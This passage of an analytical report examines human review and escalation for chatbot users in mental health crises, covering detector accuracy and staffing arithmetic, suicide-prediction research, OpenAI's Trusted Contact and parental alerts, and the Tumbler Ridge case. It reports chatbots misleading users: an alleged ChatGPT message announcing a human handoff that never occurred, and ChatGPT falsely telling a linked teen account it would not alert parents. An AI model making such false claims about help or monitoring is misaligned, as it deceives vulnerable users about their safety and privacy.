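1. Of the 1.8 million real cases, it flags 1.62 million and misses 180,000.
2. Of the other 1,198.2 million users, it wrongly flags 1%, or nearly 12 million.
3. The total is about 13.6 million flags a week, of which about 12% are right.

Suppose also that a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag and spends 30 hours a week reviewing them. Each reviewer then handles 360 flags a week, of which about 43 are real, and the company needs roughly 38,000 reviewers. If specificity rises to 99.9%, the number of flags drops to 2.8 million a week, about 57% of them are real, and 7,800 reviewers are enough.

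The table adds three variations. In the third row, the company gets the higher specificity by making the same detector stricter, so it misses more real cases. In the last two rows, a second automated filter checks everything the detector flags and discards 5% of the real cases.

| Assumed detector | People flagged a week | Flags that are right | Real cases missed | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
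| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 13.6 million | 12% | 180,000 | 37,800 |
| 90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 2.8 million | 57% | 180,000 | 7,800 |
| 70% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 2.5 million | 51% | 540,000 | 6,800 |
| First row, plus a filter that removes 90% of false alarms | 2.7 million | 56% | 261,000 | 7,600 |
| First row, plus a filter that removes 50% of false alarms | 7.5 million | 20% | 261,000 | 20,900 |

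A good second filter therefore reduces the number of reviewers needed by about 30,000, but adds 81,000 missed cases a week. Its accuracy depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If both filters are language models reading the same text, both may mistake a convincing piece of fiction for a real case, and the false alarms that get past the first filter are by definition the more confusing ones. The last row may therefore be closer to what a company would get.

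Verily's filter reached 99% specificity on one set of test messages but only 86% on another. Ordinary messages, such as requests for recipes or homework help, should be easier to classify than either set. But those tests scored single messages, whereas the calculation above allows one mistake per hundred users a week. If each user sent 50 messages a week and errors were independent, the detector would need to classify about 99.98% of harmless messages correctly to stay within that limit. In practice, errors probably cluster in the same people, such as crime novelists and nurses, which would reduce the number of users affected.

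Five minutes a case is also a guess. It is enough time to review a short exchange, but not a record as long as Sophie Rottenberg's 1,800 pages. At fifteen minutes a case, the first two rows of the table would require about 113,000 and 23,500 reviewers.

A larger share of flags would be false for psychosis and mania than for suicide risk, because the signs are rarer. Only about 6% of the flags from a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be correct, and the evidence on detection suggests that such accuracy is hardest to reach for these conditions. Running this detector alongside the suicide detector could nearly double the number of false alarms.

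### Counts from a mental health chatbot

In *Chatbot Safety* (2026), Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, reports counts from real use of Ash, the company Slingshot's purpose-built mental health chatbot. Slingshot ran a language model over 20,000 Ash conversations, and the model marked 800 as high risk for suicide or self-harm. Ash's built-in classifier had flagged 456 of those. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and judged 80 to be high risk, so more than three-quarters of the 344 were false alarms.

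Ash had already given an appropriate crisis response in 77 of the 80, so Insel counts only three misses among the 800, or 0.38%. That is a reasonable way to judge Ash's replies. Under a system of human review, however, all 80 would be misses, because the classifier would have sent none of them to a reviewer. Even if all 456 of its catches were real, the classifier's sensitivity would be at most 85%, and any cases that both programs missed would lower it further.

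On the same generous reading, about 2.7% of the conversations were high risk. At that prevalence, the detector whose flags are right 12% of the time on ChatGPT's users would be right about 71% of the time. A service whose users come for mental health support could therefore run human review with much less wasted work and needless intrusion into private conversations than a general-purpose chatbot could.

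### Recognising a disclosure and predicting a death

A "real case" in these calculations is a person who has expressed suicidal planning or intent. Predicting whether that person will die by suicide is a separate and far harder problem.

The World Health Organization (WHO) puts the global suicide rate for 2021 at 8.9 per 100,000 people, according to UN News (2025). At that rate, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would have about 107,000 suicides a year, or some 2,050 a week. Even if all of those deaths were among the 1.8 million people who showed explicit signs that week, and the detector flagged exactly those people, only about one in 900 of them would die that week. Including the false alarms from the first row of the table, about one in 6,600 flagged people would die. These figures are rough because users differ from the world's population in age and country, but no plausible correction would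 make a flag a reliable predictor of death.

WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* suggests there may be more than 20 non-fatal attempts for each adult death. At 20 attempts per death, and with the same extreme assumption that they all occur among the 1.8 million, about one person in 44 would make an attempt that week.

Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies from 50 years in *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017). They found that individual risk factors predicted these outcomes only slightly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved over that time. They hoped that machine learning, which can combine many factors, would do better.

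*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (2018) used American health records to score patients' risk over the following 90 days. For visits to mental health specialists, the model scored a visit that preceded a suicide higher than one that did not about 86% of the time. The 5% of visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the deaths. Yet only about one in 385 patients in that top group (0.26%) died by suicide within the 90 days.

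In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), Belsher and colleagues also found that models ranked people well by risk but predicted suicide poorly. Overall classification was mostly good across the 64 models, but in most of them no more than 1% of the people flagged later died by suicide.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the newest of these meta-analyses, combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed groups of patients over time, the algorithms flagged 45% of those who later died by suicide and 5% of those who did not. About 6% of flags were correct in populations where suicide was much more common than usual, compared with an estimated 0.1% in the general population. Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms were no better than older questionnaires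 and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They rated only three of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias.

A direct statement of suicidal thoughts may not be much more informative than a health record, according to *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* (2017). In meta-analyses of psychiatric inpatients and recently discharged patients, the odds of suicide were less than three times as high among those with suicidal ideation as among those without. Among patients with mood disorders, the difference was not statistically significant. All these patients were already ill enough to need care, so the difference may be larger among chatbot users. Months of private conversation might also contain signals that health records lack, but the prediction studies were not designed to test that.

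### Guidance against risk scores

*Self-harm* (2022), a guideline from NICE, the institute that sets clinical standards in England, tells clinicians not to use risk scales, or a division into low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or to decide who should be offered treatment. It says they should instead ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) extends this approach to all mental health practitioners in England. It points out that suicidal impulses can change within minutes, and that four in five patients who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services were rated as low or no risk at their last contact. The ratings could still carry some information, because if clinicians rate nearly all their patients as low risk, most deaths will occur in that group. But the figure does show that it would be dangerous to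 treat a low score as a reason to do nothing.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. They identified 167 models and found five that performed well when tested on new groups of people. They also point out that the evidence review behind NICE's recommendation included only two studies. Services must allocate limited resources somehow, and without a model they rely on a clinician's impression. This is a fair objection, but Seyedsalehi and colleagues rated every study that developed a model, and all but two of the external tests, at high risk of bias.

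NICE's alternative is to give everyone who has harmed themselves a full assessment by a mental health professional, which no chatbot company could do for 1.8 million people a week. A company would have to choose whom to help first, and the evidence supports basing that choice on what people say and need now rather than on a computed probability of death. Neither a reviewer nor software can predict with any confidence which users will die within a month, but a reviewer can reasonably ask whether a user is alone tonight, has a plan, or wants to talk to someone.

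### Matching the threshold to the step

A detector usually produces a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be to trigger any action. A lower threshold catches more real cases but causes more false alarms. The right threshold depends on what that action is.

Let p be the probability that a user really is in the state the step is meant for. Let B be the harm that the step prevents if so, after subtracting any harm the step itself does to that person. Let C be the cost of taking the step when the user is not in that state. The expected benefit is p × B and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Escalating is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which happens when:

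p > C ÷ (B + C)

The values below are invented, and only show how the rule works.

| Step | Cost of a false alarm (C) | Harm prevented in a real case (B) | Act when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a helpline card | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Human review | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| Police visit | 900 | 600 | 60% |

An unnecessary helpline card briefly irritates a user. An unnecessary police visit can be frightening or dangerous. A visit can also harm someone who really is suicidal, which reduces B. If a step does more harm than good even to the people it is meant for, B is negative and no level of certainty justifies the step.

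Marek's remark that it would be easier not to wake up probably passes the first threshold and may well pass the second. The third threshold, for sending the police, should depend on whether he is likely to act very soon, not just on whether he is likely to have suicidal thoughts. The prediction studies give little reason to think that software can estimate how likely he is to act very soon, so a person would need to talk to him first.

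The rule also applies to each user separately. In the second row of the staffing table, 57% of flags are right, but the probability that a flag is right could be 5% for some users and 99% for others. A company that sent the police to every flagged user because 57% looked acceptable would be misusing the figure.

Health economists have done a version of this calculation with real costs. *Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction among primary care patients* examined how accurate a prediction method must be to be worth using to target an intervention. In the simulation work that Spittal and colleagues describe, a programme of active contact and follow-up could be cost-effective if the method caught at least 17% of cases at 95% specificity. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a more intensive treatment, required at least 36%. A chatbot company would also have to account for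 users' loss of privacy and for those who stop confiding because they know someone may be reading, both of which are harder to price.

A shortage of reviewers raises the threshold further. When every reviewer is busy, five minutes spent on a false alarm keep a person in danger waiting that much longer, so C grows with the length of the queue.

### The load compared with a national crisis line

The 988 Lifeline received more than 8 million calls, texts and chats in 2025, according to SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency that funds it. More than 200 local centres handle these contacts, which average about 154,000 a week. In the less accurate of the two main scenarios, one week of ChatGPT flags would outnumber a year of 988 contacts.

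This compares ChatGPT's users worldwide with a hotline that serves only the United States. Insel assumes that 16% to 18% of ChatGPT's users are American. At 17%, and if Americans show the signs as often as other users, about 306,000 people in the United States would disclose suicidal planning or intent to ChatGPT each week, roughly twice the number of contacts 988 receives. American users would account for about 2.3 million flags a week at 99% specificity and 480,000 at 99.9%.

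Assuming each 988 contact takes 20 minutes, roughly 1,700 people could handle them all if each spent 30 hours a week in conversation. A service that runs day and night needs more, because staff must also be on duty when the phones are quiet. Even in the more favourable scenario, the 7,800 reviewers needed would be several times the 1,700. They would have to read dozens of languages, and they would only decide which cases to pass on.

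Whoever receives those cases will need staff as well. If ChatGPT offered a warm handoff to 988 to every American whose disclosure it correctly flagged, and one in ten accepted, the line would receive about 27,500 extra contacts a week, an increase of 18%.

The line has handled growth of that size before. Its volume rose by 23% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that contacts in March 2026 were nearly 50% above their level two years earlier. GAO's *HHS and VA Hotlines* (2026) reports that the agencies responsible for 988 and two other federal hotlines lost some of the staff who oversee or operate them in the 2025 fiscal year, although groups representing callers reported no change in service. Handoffs from chatbots would add to this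 growth, and the estimate covers only one company's product.

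## Human review and handoff in services that have tried it

### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

Reviewing every flagged ChatGPT conversation could take thousands of people. OpenAI limits the number of conversations to review with Trusted Contact, launched for adults in May 2026, by covering only users who sign up. If 1% of users signed up, and they showed warning signs as often as everyone else, the earlier estimates of 7,800 and 37,800 reviewers would fall to 78 and 378.

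OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process:

1. The user names one adult in the settings, such as a friend or relative. That person has a week to accept, and the feature stays off until they do.
2. Software monitors the user's conversations for talk of self-harm that may indicate a serious safety concern.
3. When the software finds some, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact and suggests ways to begin.
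4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or the app. It gives only the general reason for concern and asks the contact to check in, with no quotations or transcripts.

Warning the user first is unusual. According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation goes to the reviewers for this purpose only if the user has received the warning. The user therefore knows that a stranger may be reading, and has a chance to speak to the contact before OpenAI does. But a user who wants to hide the danger also knows this, and can remove the contact in the settings at any time.

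No clinician speaks to the user. The reviewers decide only whether to message the contact, who then has to respond. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises that person to ask directly about suicide, listen, help the user find professional support, and call the emergency services if the danger seems immediate. It also tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe. But a friend with no training still has to judge how serious the situation is without knowing what the user wrote. In the terms used earlier, Trusted Contact combines human review with third-party notification, and the user agrees to both in advance. It does not include a warm handoff or a human takeover.

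It would help Marek only if he had named his sister, or someone else, before he fell ill. Even then, his remark about not waking up might lead to a flag, but his sleepless week and his belief about the radio would not, because the help page mentions only suicide as a reason for review.

Few people may know that they can sign up for Trusted Contact. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), Rhitu Chatterjee asked her editor and several other ChatGPT users whether the app had told them about the feature. It had not told any of them, or her. A colleague then opened a new account, and the app did not mention the feature during setup. When she asked about it in voice mode, the chatbot first suggested that she was thinking of a different app. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type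 about suicidal thoughts and significant distress.

That is a poor time to start, because the contact still has to accept. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention non-profit, told NPR that people in her peer support groups wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts would sign up, because those seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. If she is right, the feature will mostly reach people who already have someone to talk to.

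### Alerts to parents

Trusted Contact grew out of a feature for teenagers. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their child's and receive an alert if a small trained team sees signs of acute distress. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false and argued that this was better than staying silent. It was also working out when to call the police or other emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent.

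OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists three situations that the alerts now cover: serious self-harm concerns, signs of disordered eating, and the closure of a teenager's account over conversations about violence. Parents never see the conversation. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts, which ends the alerts, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so.

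The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports the most detailed outside test. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American organisation that campaigns for children's safety online. Its testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent account, and disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

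Two accounts that testers had used for weeks did produce alerts, two each. On the first, one alert came three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after. On the second, which testers used after OpenAI introduced a new mode for teenagers in August 2026, both came within an hour of testing on the topic. None of the alerts gave the time of the conversation that triggered it, so a parent could not tell whether the danger was an hour or several days old.

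OpenAI disputes the test. Its spokesman said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that linking takes several hours to become active and that the testers had not waited long enough. The institute replied that several of its accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts. Some of the trials were therefore fair, though fewer than it first appears. The activation period could explain a three-hour delay, but hardly a three-day one. The institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's accumulated history than on how serious a single disclosure is. That would fit what the testers saw, but four alerts are too few to establish it.

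When the institute tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, explicit disclosures of the same kind led to a faster response, with a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. Those apps have far fewer users and a narrower purpose, and the prevalence figures for Ash suggest that a larger share of their flags would be correct.

The alerts also have no category for psychosis or mania. On one linked account, a tester described going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, symptoms close to Marek's. The tester then said this was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, but it still recommended talking to an adult.

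### What other companies offer

Other large companies have mostly kept to directing users to crisis resources. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that a classifier checks conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with helplines for the user's country. Google's Gemini also shows crisis resources. Character.AI introduced a pop-up in 2024 that directs users to a crisis line. In November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters, which reduces teenagers' exposure but doesn't bring in a human.

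Meta has gone further for teenagers, with third-party notification. In February 2026 it announced that Instagram would alert supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searched for terms associated with suicide or self-harm, and that it was building similar alerts for conversations with its AI. None of these announcements included a way for the chatbot itself to connect adults live to a human helper.

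### A handoff to nobody

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old American, died by suicide in mid-2025 after talking with ChatGPT for about four hours. His parents are suing OpenAI. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that they allege ChatGPT displayed a safety message announcing a handoff to a human, but connected him to nobody and continued the conversation itself. This remains an allegation. A California court is handling the case together with similar ones, according to *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* by Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing the family.

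A language model produces text that fits the conversation, and a message about bringing in a trained person fits very well when someone is in danger. An actual handoff needs separate software to open a connection and a person on duty at the other end. Unless the service's designers tie the message to that connection, the chatbot can send it when no handoff is happening. A fixed message written by the company could be just as false if nobody had built the service behind it.

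A false handoff differs from the failures of detection and response described earlier because the software has recognised the danger and named the right kind of help. A transcript test might even score it well for guiding the user to human care. But a user who believes a counsellor is coming has a reason to wait instead of calling someone else. A friend who sees the message may also assume that a professional has taken charge. Once the user learns that no counsellor is coming, a real offer of help will be harder to believe.

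What a chatbot can truthfully tell a user depends on what the service can do. For a ChatGPT user without a trusted contact, the message might read: "I'm a computer program. I can't bring a person into this chat or alert anyone for you. In the United States, you can call or text 988 to reach a trained counsellor now." For a user who has named a contact, it might read: "Someone at OpenAI may read this conversation and may ask your sister to check on you. This could take an hour or more, and the person at OpenAI won't reply to you here. If you might act before then, please call emergency services." A service that can hand the chat to a counsellor should announce the counsellor only after that person has joined, and should tell the user if nobody is free.

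Chatbots can also wrongly deny that a parent may be alerted. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT told a 16-year-old's test account that it would not contact parents, although the account was linked to a parent and alerts were on. A teenager who confided in the chatbot on that basis might learn about the alerts only when a parent responded to one. This finding and the voice-mode test, in which the chatbot did not recognise Trusted Contact, suggest that companies should not let a model improvise answers about who may read a conversation.

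### Older systems with people behind the software

Facebook used software to search posts and live videos for signs of suicidal intent, and human reviewers checked what it flagged. In 2017 Facebook extended the system to most of the world, but not to the European Union, where privacy law is stricter. Reviewers could send the person support resources or ask local emergency services to visit. In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the system had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. Facebook had more than two billion users, so this was fewer than one visit per 500,000 users. Human review evidently doesn't have to lead to mass police visits, but the figure does not show how many of the 3,500 were in danger or whether the visits helped them.

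Schools provide better evidence on false alarms, because someone who knows the pupil follows up each alert. Many American districts use software such as Gaggle, which scans pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and other trouble. Gaggle's own staff check what the software finds before alerting the school. In 2025 the Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, that listed more than 1,200 incidents over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework.

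Those alerts covered more than suicide, and officials can be wrong to dismiss one, but a paid reviewer had already let each of them through. The staffing table is based on the assumption that reviewers would separate real cases from false ones, but in Lawrence the schools did a large part of that work. Chatbot companies should perhaps expect relatives or crisis lines to do a similar share.

The closest supervision was in a randomised clinical trial of Therabot, a chatbot that Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College had designed to treat depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The trial, published in 2025, included 210 adults. Staff read the messages they exchanged with Therabot and contacted participants when necessary. Staff stepped in 15 times for safety reasons, such as an expression of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate Therabot had written,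 such as medical advice.

Participants' symptoms improved more than those of a waiting-list group, but the trial tested a chatbot under human supervision, so it does not show that the chatbot would be safe unsupervised. Almost half the interventions corrected the chatbot's mistakes. Trusted Contact's reviewers decide only whether to notify someone and do not correct what ChatGPT wrote to the user. The Dartmouth team also had advantages that a consumer service lacks, because it had enrolled the participants itself, knew how to reach them and had told them about the monitoring.

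Purpose-built commercial services fall between the trial and ChatGPT. Clinicians found 80 high-risk conversations that Ash's classifier had missed, but they were checking its accuracy for a study, not on duty to help. Insel argues that such services should go beyond displaying a helpline number and offer warm handoffs to crisis services, staff who book appointments, and a way to alert a human when someone is at high risk. He presents these as an opportunity, not as something Ash already does.

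### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for calling the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a British Columbia resident who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, and management decided against it. OpenAI closed the account. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, five of them students at the local secondary school, and then took her own life.

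The danger here was violence against others, and nobody has published the conversations, so the case is little evidence of how reviewers would judge a suicidal or psychotic user. But it is a rare public example of what happens after software flags a conversation. The software worked and trained people read the material, so what happened next depended on their rule for when to alert someone outside the service.

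The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rule for alerting police required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI said it had not identified credible or imminent planning. The shooting came eight months after OpenAI banned the suspect's account, so the reviewers may well have applied the rule correctly. But requiring imminence excludes dangerous people who are not yet ready to act, and users seldom state when they plan to act.

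In principle, closing the account also meant that OpenAI could no longer see her activity. After the police released her name, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. A ban may protect a company's service from misuse, but it doesn't bring a human into the case, and it gives the user a reason to be more careful next time. For someone in a psychiatric crisis, it could also remove a source of support without replacing it.

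Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting that the company had already loosened its criteria for referring cases to the police. Reviewers could now refer a case even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts helped with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account. She also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular checks on the automated system's thresholds. OpenAI later introduced alerts to parents about accounts closed over violence.

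The admission shows how much depended on the wording of the rule, since OpenAI would have sent the same messages to the police under a different one. It doesn't show that the new rule is better overall, because OpenAI judged the account after learning what its owner had done, and a looser rule will also catch people who write violent fiction or vent their anger. Nobody outside the company can compare the benefit with the needless police visits without knowing how many accounts met each version of the rule.

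O'Leary said the work on the criteria took place "several months ago", but Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If they took effect before February, OpenAI could have reviewed accounts it had closed under the old rule. In March the minister, Evan Solomon, said the company would now review those accounts and report to the police any old cases that met the new standard. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this.

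The law scholar Michael Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, calls for companies to be more open about how they handle such cases instead of lowering the threshold for referring them to the police. Transparency and police reporting may conflict less than his title suggests, because published criteria and counts would also show whether more referrals were doing any good.

The published threshold concerns harm to others, so it provides no guidance on a suicidal user. The Trusted Contact standard, that a conversation "may indicate a serious safety concern", is much lower, which fits the lesser harm of a false alarm. Neither standard covers what a reviewer should do when an adult is in immediate danger and has not named a trusted contact.

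### Text without the person, and results without outcomes

Human reviewers of chatbot conversations have only the text. O'Leary defended the original decision as based on what OpenAI "could see at that time", but OpenAI could not see the second account or the user's home or history. A crisis counsellor can ask a question and hear how the person answers, though Insel points out that most people who die by suicide deny any intent when a clinician asks. A reviewer who cannot ask anything has even less to go on, although people sometimes tell a chatbot what they hide from clinicians, as Sophie Rottenberg did.

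Trusted Contact alerts someone who knows the user but doesn't show them what the user wrote, which only the reviewer sees. If the feature had existed in 2024 and Sophie had named one of her parents, a notice might have reached them in November, a month before she told them she was suicidal. It would not have mentioned her plan or that she was misleading her therapist, because OpenAI withholds such details to protect users' privacy. Without that protection, fewer people might sign up. If users could give permission in advance for their contact to call a trained reviewer back, the contact would learn more, though OpenAI's "small team" would then need many more people.

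The companies have published little evidence of whether these measures work. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but gave no number. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* describes families' engagement with parental controls as "encouraging". Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, ask how many families have linked their accounts, how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one. Those figures would describe only the process. To judge the benefit, researchers would also need to know how many contacts reached the user, what they found, and whether users who received a warning stopped confiding in the chatbot.

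Signposting, the most common measure, has the same gap. Insel found little evidence that displaying a crisis line number is effective. He knew of only one study of uptake, by the peer support service Koko. About a third of users said they would follow through, but nobody checked how many called, and Insel suspects the true figure is far lower. The study did identify a promising way to increase uptake. A randomised trial comparing a phone number with a warm handoff would therefore be worthwhile, and it would not require reading the conversations of people who had not agreed to take part.

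Governments have had difficulty getting information about even a single case. British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California, and its attorney general complained that the company had refused to hand over the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In February 2026, the province's privacy commissioner, whose office is independent of the government, asked for OpenAI's policies, practices and specific interactions with Van Rootselaar, and in September ordered the company to produce them. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*).

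## What escalation does to the person: help, harm and consent

The argument for escalation runs as follows:

1. The user is in danger.
2. Contact with another person lowers that danger.
3. The user will not seek such contact unaided.
4. The service should therefore bring it about.

Even if the three factual claims are true, the conclusion also depends on how escalation affects people who did not ask for it and how other users behave once they know it can happen.

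### Who is in danger, and who would seek help anyway

The danger in a suicidal crisis may last only a short time. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs peer support groups. She said that people with overwhelming suicidal urges can see only one way out, and do not realise that they are unlikely to feel as strongly in a few days or even hours. If so, getting someone through a single night can matter a great deal.

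The main objection is that many crises are not suicidal. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. Each survey respondent described one memorable occasion. About 40% had gone to the chatbot after a distressing event involving another person, such as a bereavement or a partner's infidelity. Most of the others said that an existing condition had worsened or that life had become too much. Only four described active suicidal thoughts. A service that treated all acute distress as danger would often interrupt people who are grieving or have quarrelled with someone.

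The claim that people will not seek help on their own has better support. *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Of them, 62.4% said they had turned to AI because they did not want to burden or worry anyone, and 53% feared judgement or misunderstanding. Fewer mentioned cost (30.7%) or the wait for professional help (29.2%).

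But 71.3% of the same people were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so most had already found some human help. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, 60% took a constructive step after talking to the chatbot: 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend or relative, and 22% used a coping technique. These figures don't show whether they told anyone the worst of what they were going through. Sophie Rottenberg had a therapist too. The claim best fits the 16.3% of participants in the larger survey who had no support except AI. Among them, 70% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with 51.5% of the whole sample.

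### What crisis lines achieve

The newest evidence on human help is a study of the 988 Lifeline by Vishal Patel and colleagues, published in April 2026. They used death certificates from 1999 to 2022 to project how many young people would have died by suicide if the line had never opened. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports 35,529 suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34, against 39,901 projected. Deaths were 18.2% below the projection in the states where answered calls rose most, compared with 10.6% in states with low uptake.

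*988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026) describes two further checks: the reduction was smaller among people over 65, who are less likely to use the line, and there was no similar change in England. Patel's team could not say that 988 was the sole cause. Deaths fell well below the projection even where uptake was low, so something besides the extra calls probably contributed. The difference of 7.6 percentage points between the two groups of states is a better guide to the effect of the calls, but it assumes that the states were otherwise alike.

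Later figures are less encouraging. According to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026), suicides at all ages rose by nearly 250 in 2025 while contacts with 988 kept growing. A rise that small does not refute the finding on young adults, but more contacts evidently do not guarantee fewer deaths. The line also reaches some of the people at highest risk least well. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (Aubel, Lund and colleagues, 2026) notes that men aged 75 and over have one of the highest suicide rates in the United States, at 40.7 per 100,000 in 2023.

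Callers mostly report benefit. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2018), in *Follow-up with Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, interviewed 550 people who had received follow-up calls from a crisis centre. About 80% said the calls had helped to stop them from killing themselves. The study had no comparison group, and callers can be wrong about what saved them, but the result suggests that a second contact is worth having. A chatbot that ends its involvement after handing the user over would miss the chance to follow up.

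Nearly all this evidence comes from people who chose to call or agreed to be called back. People who had decided against human contact may respond quite differently to escalation without their consent. The results therefore support a warm handoff, which the user accepts, much more strongly than they support a human takeover or a police visit.

### Emergency dispatch and involuntary admission

Fewer than 2% of contacts with the 988 crisis line lead to an emergency dispatch, according to the federal agency that funds it. At 8 million contacts a year, that could still mean as many as 160,000 dispatches.

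*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) examined 491 calls in which the worker judged the danger to be imminent. The worker got the caller to cooperate in staying safe in about three-quarters of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter. Talking usually made a forced visit unnecessary, even on the most dangerous calls. Someone who only reads flagged conversations cannot try talking first, and would presumably send emergency services to some people whom a counsellor could have persuaded to cooperate.

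That study recorded what workers did, and there is little evidence on how people fare after a dispatch. Sending police can endanger the person, but the risk is hard to quantify. In The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the United States, about one in five of those killed had a known mental illness. Many of those encounters were not welfare checks, and the database does not count visits that ended well, so it cannot be used to estimate the risk of any one visit. Some places can send a mobile crisis team instead. According to *Is access to crisis teams associated with changes in behavioral health mortality?*, such a team typically includes a licensed clinician who assesses the person and connects them to further care.

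A visit may also end in an involuntary stay in hospital. The effect of such stays is hard to measure because people who are admitted are usually more ill than those who are not. In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy (2025) addressed this problem by studying Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where chance largely determines which doctor evaluates a person, and some doctors admit people more readily than others. Among people whom some doctors would have admitted and others would not, admission roughly doubled the chance of death by suicide or overdose in the next three months. Disruption to housing and earnings may be part of the reason.

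The finding comes from one county and does not apply to people so ill that every doctor would admit them. But software working from text alone would probably flag many borderline cases, and those are the cases in which admission appears to have done harm.

### Why people hide suicidal thoughts

Fear of hospital also affects what people say before any escalation. In *Lying in Psychotherapy* (2016), Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber surveyed 547 therapy clients, and 31% said they had lied to their therapist about thoughts of suicide. Many of the others presumably had no such thoughts to hide, so the share who lied must be higher among clients who did.

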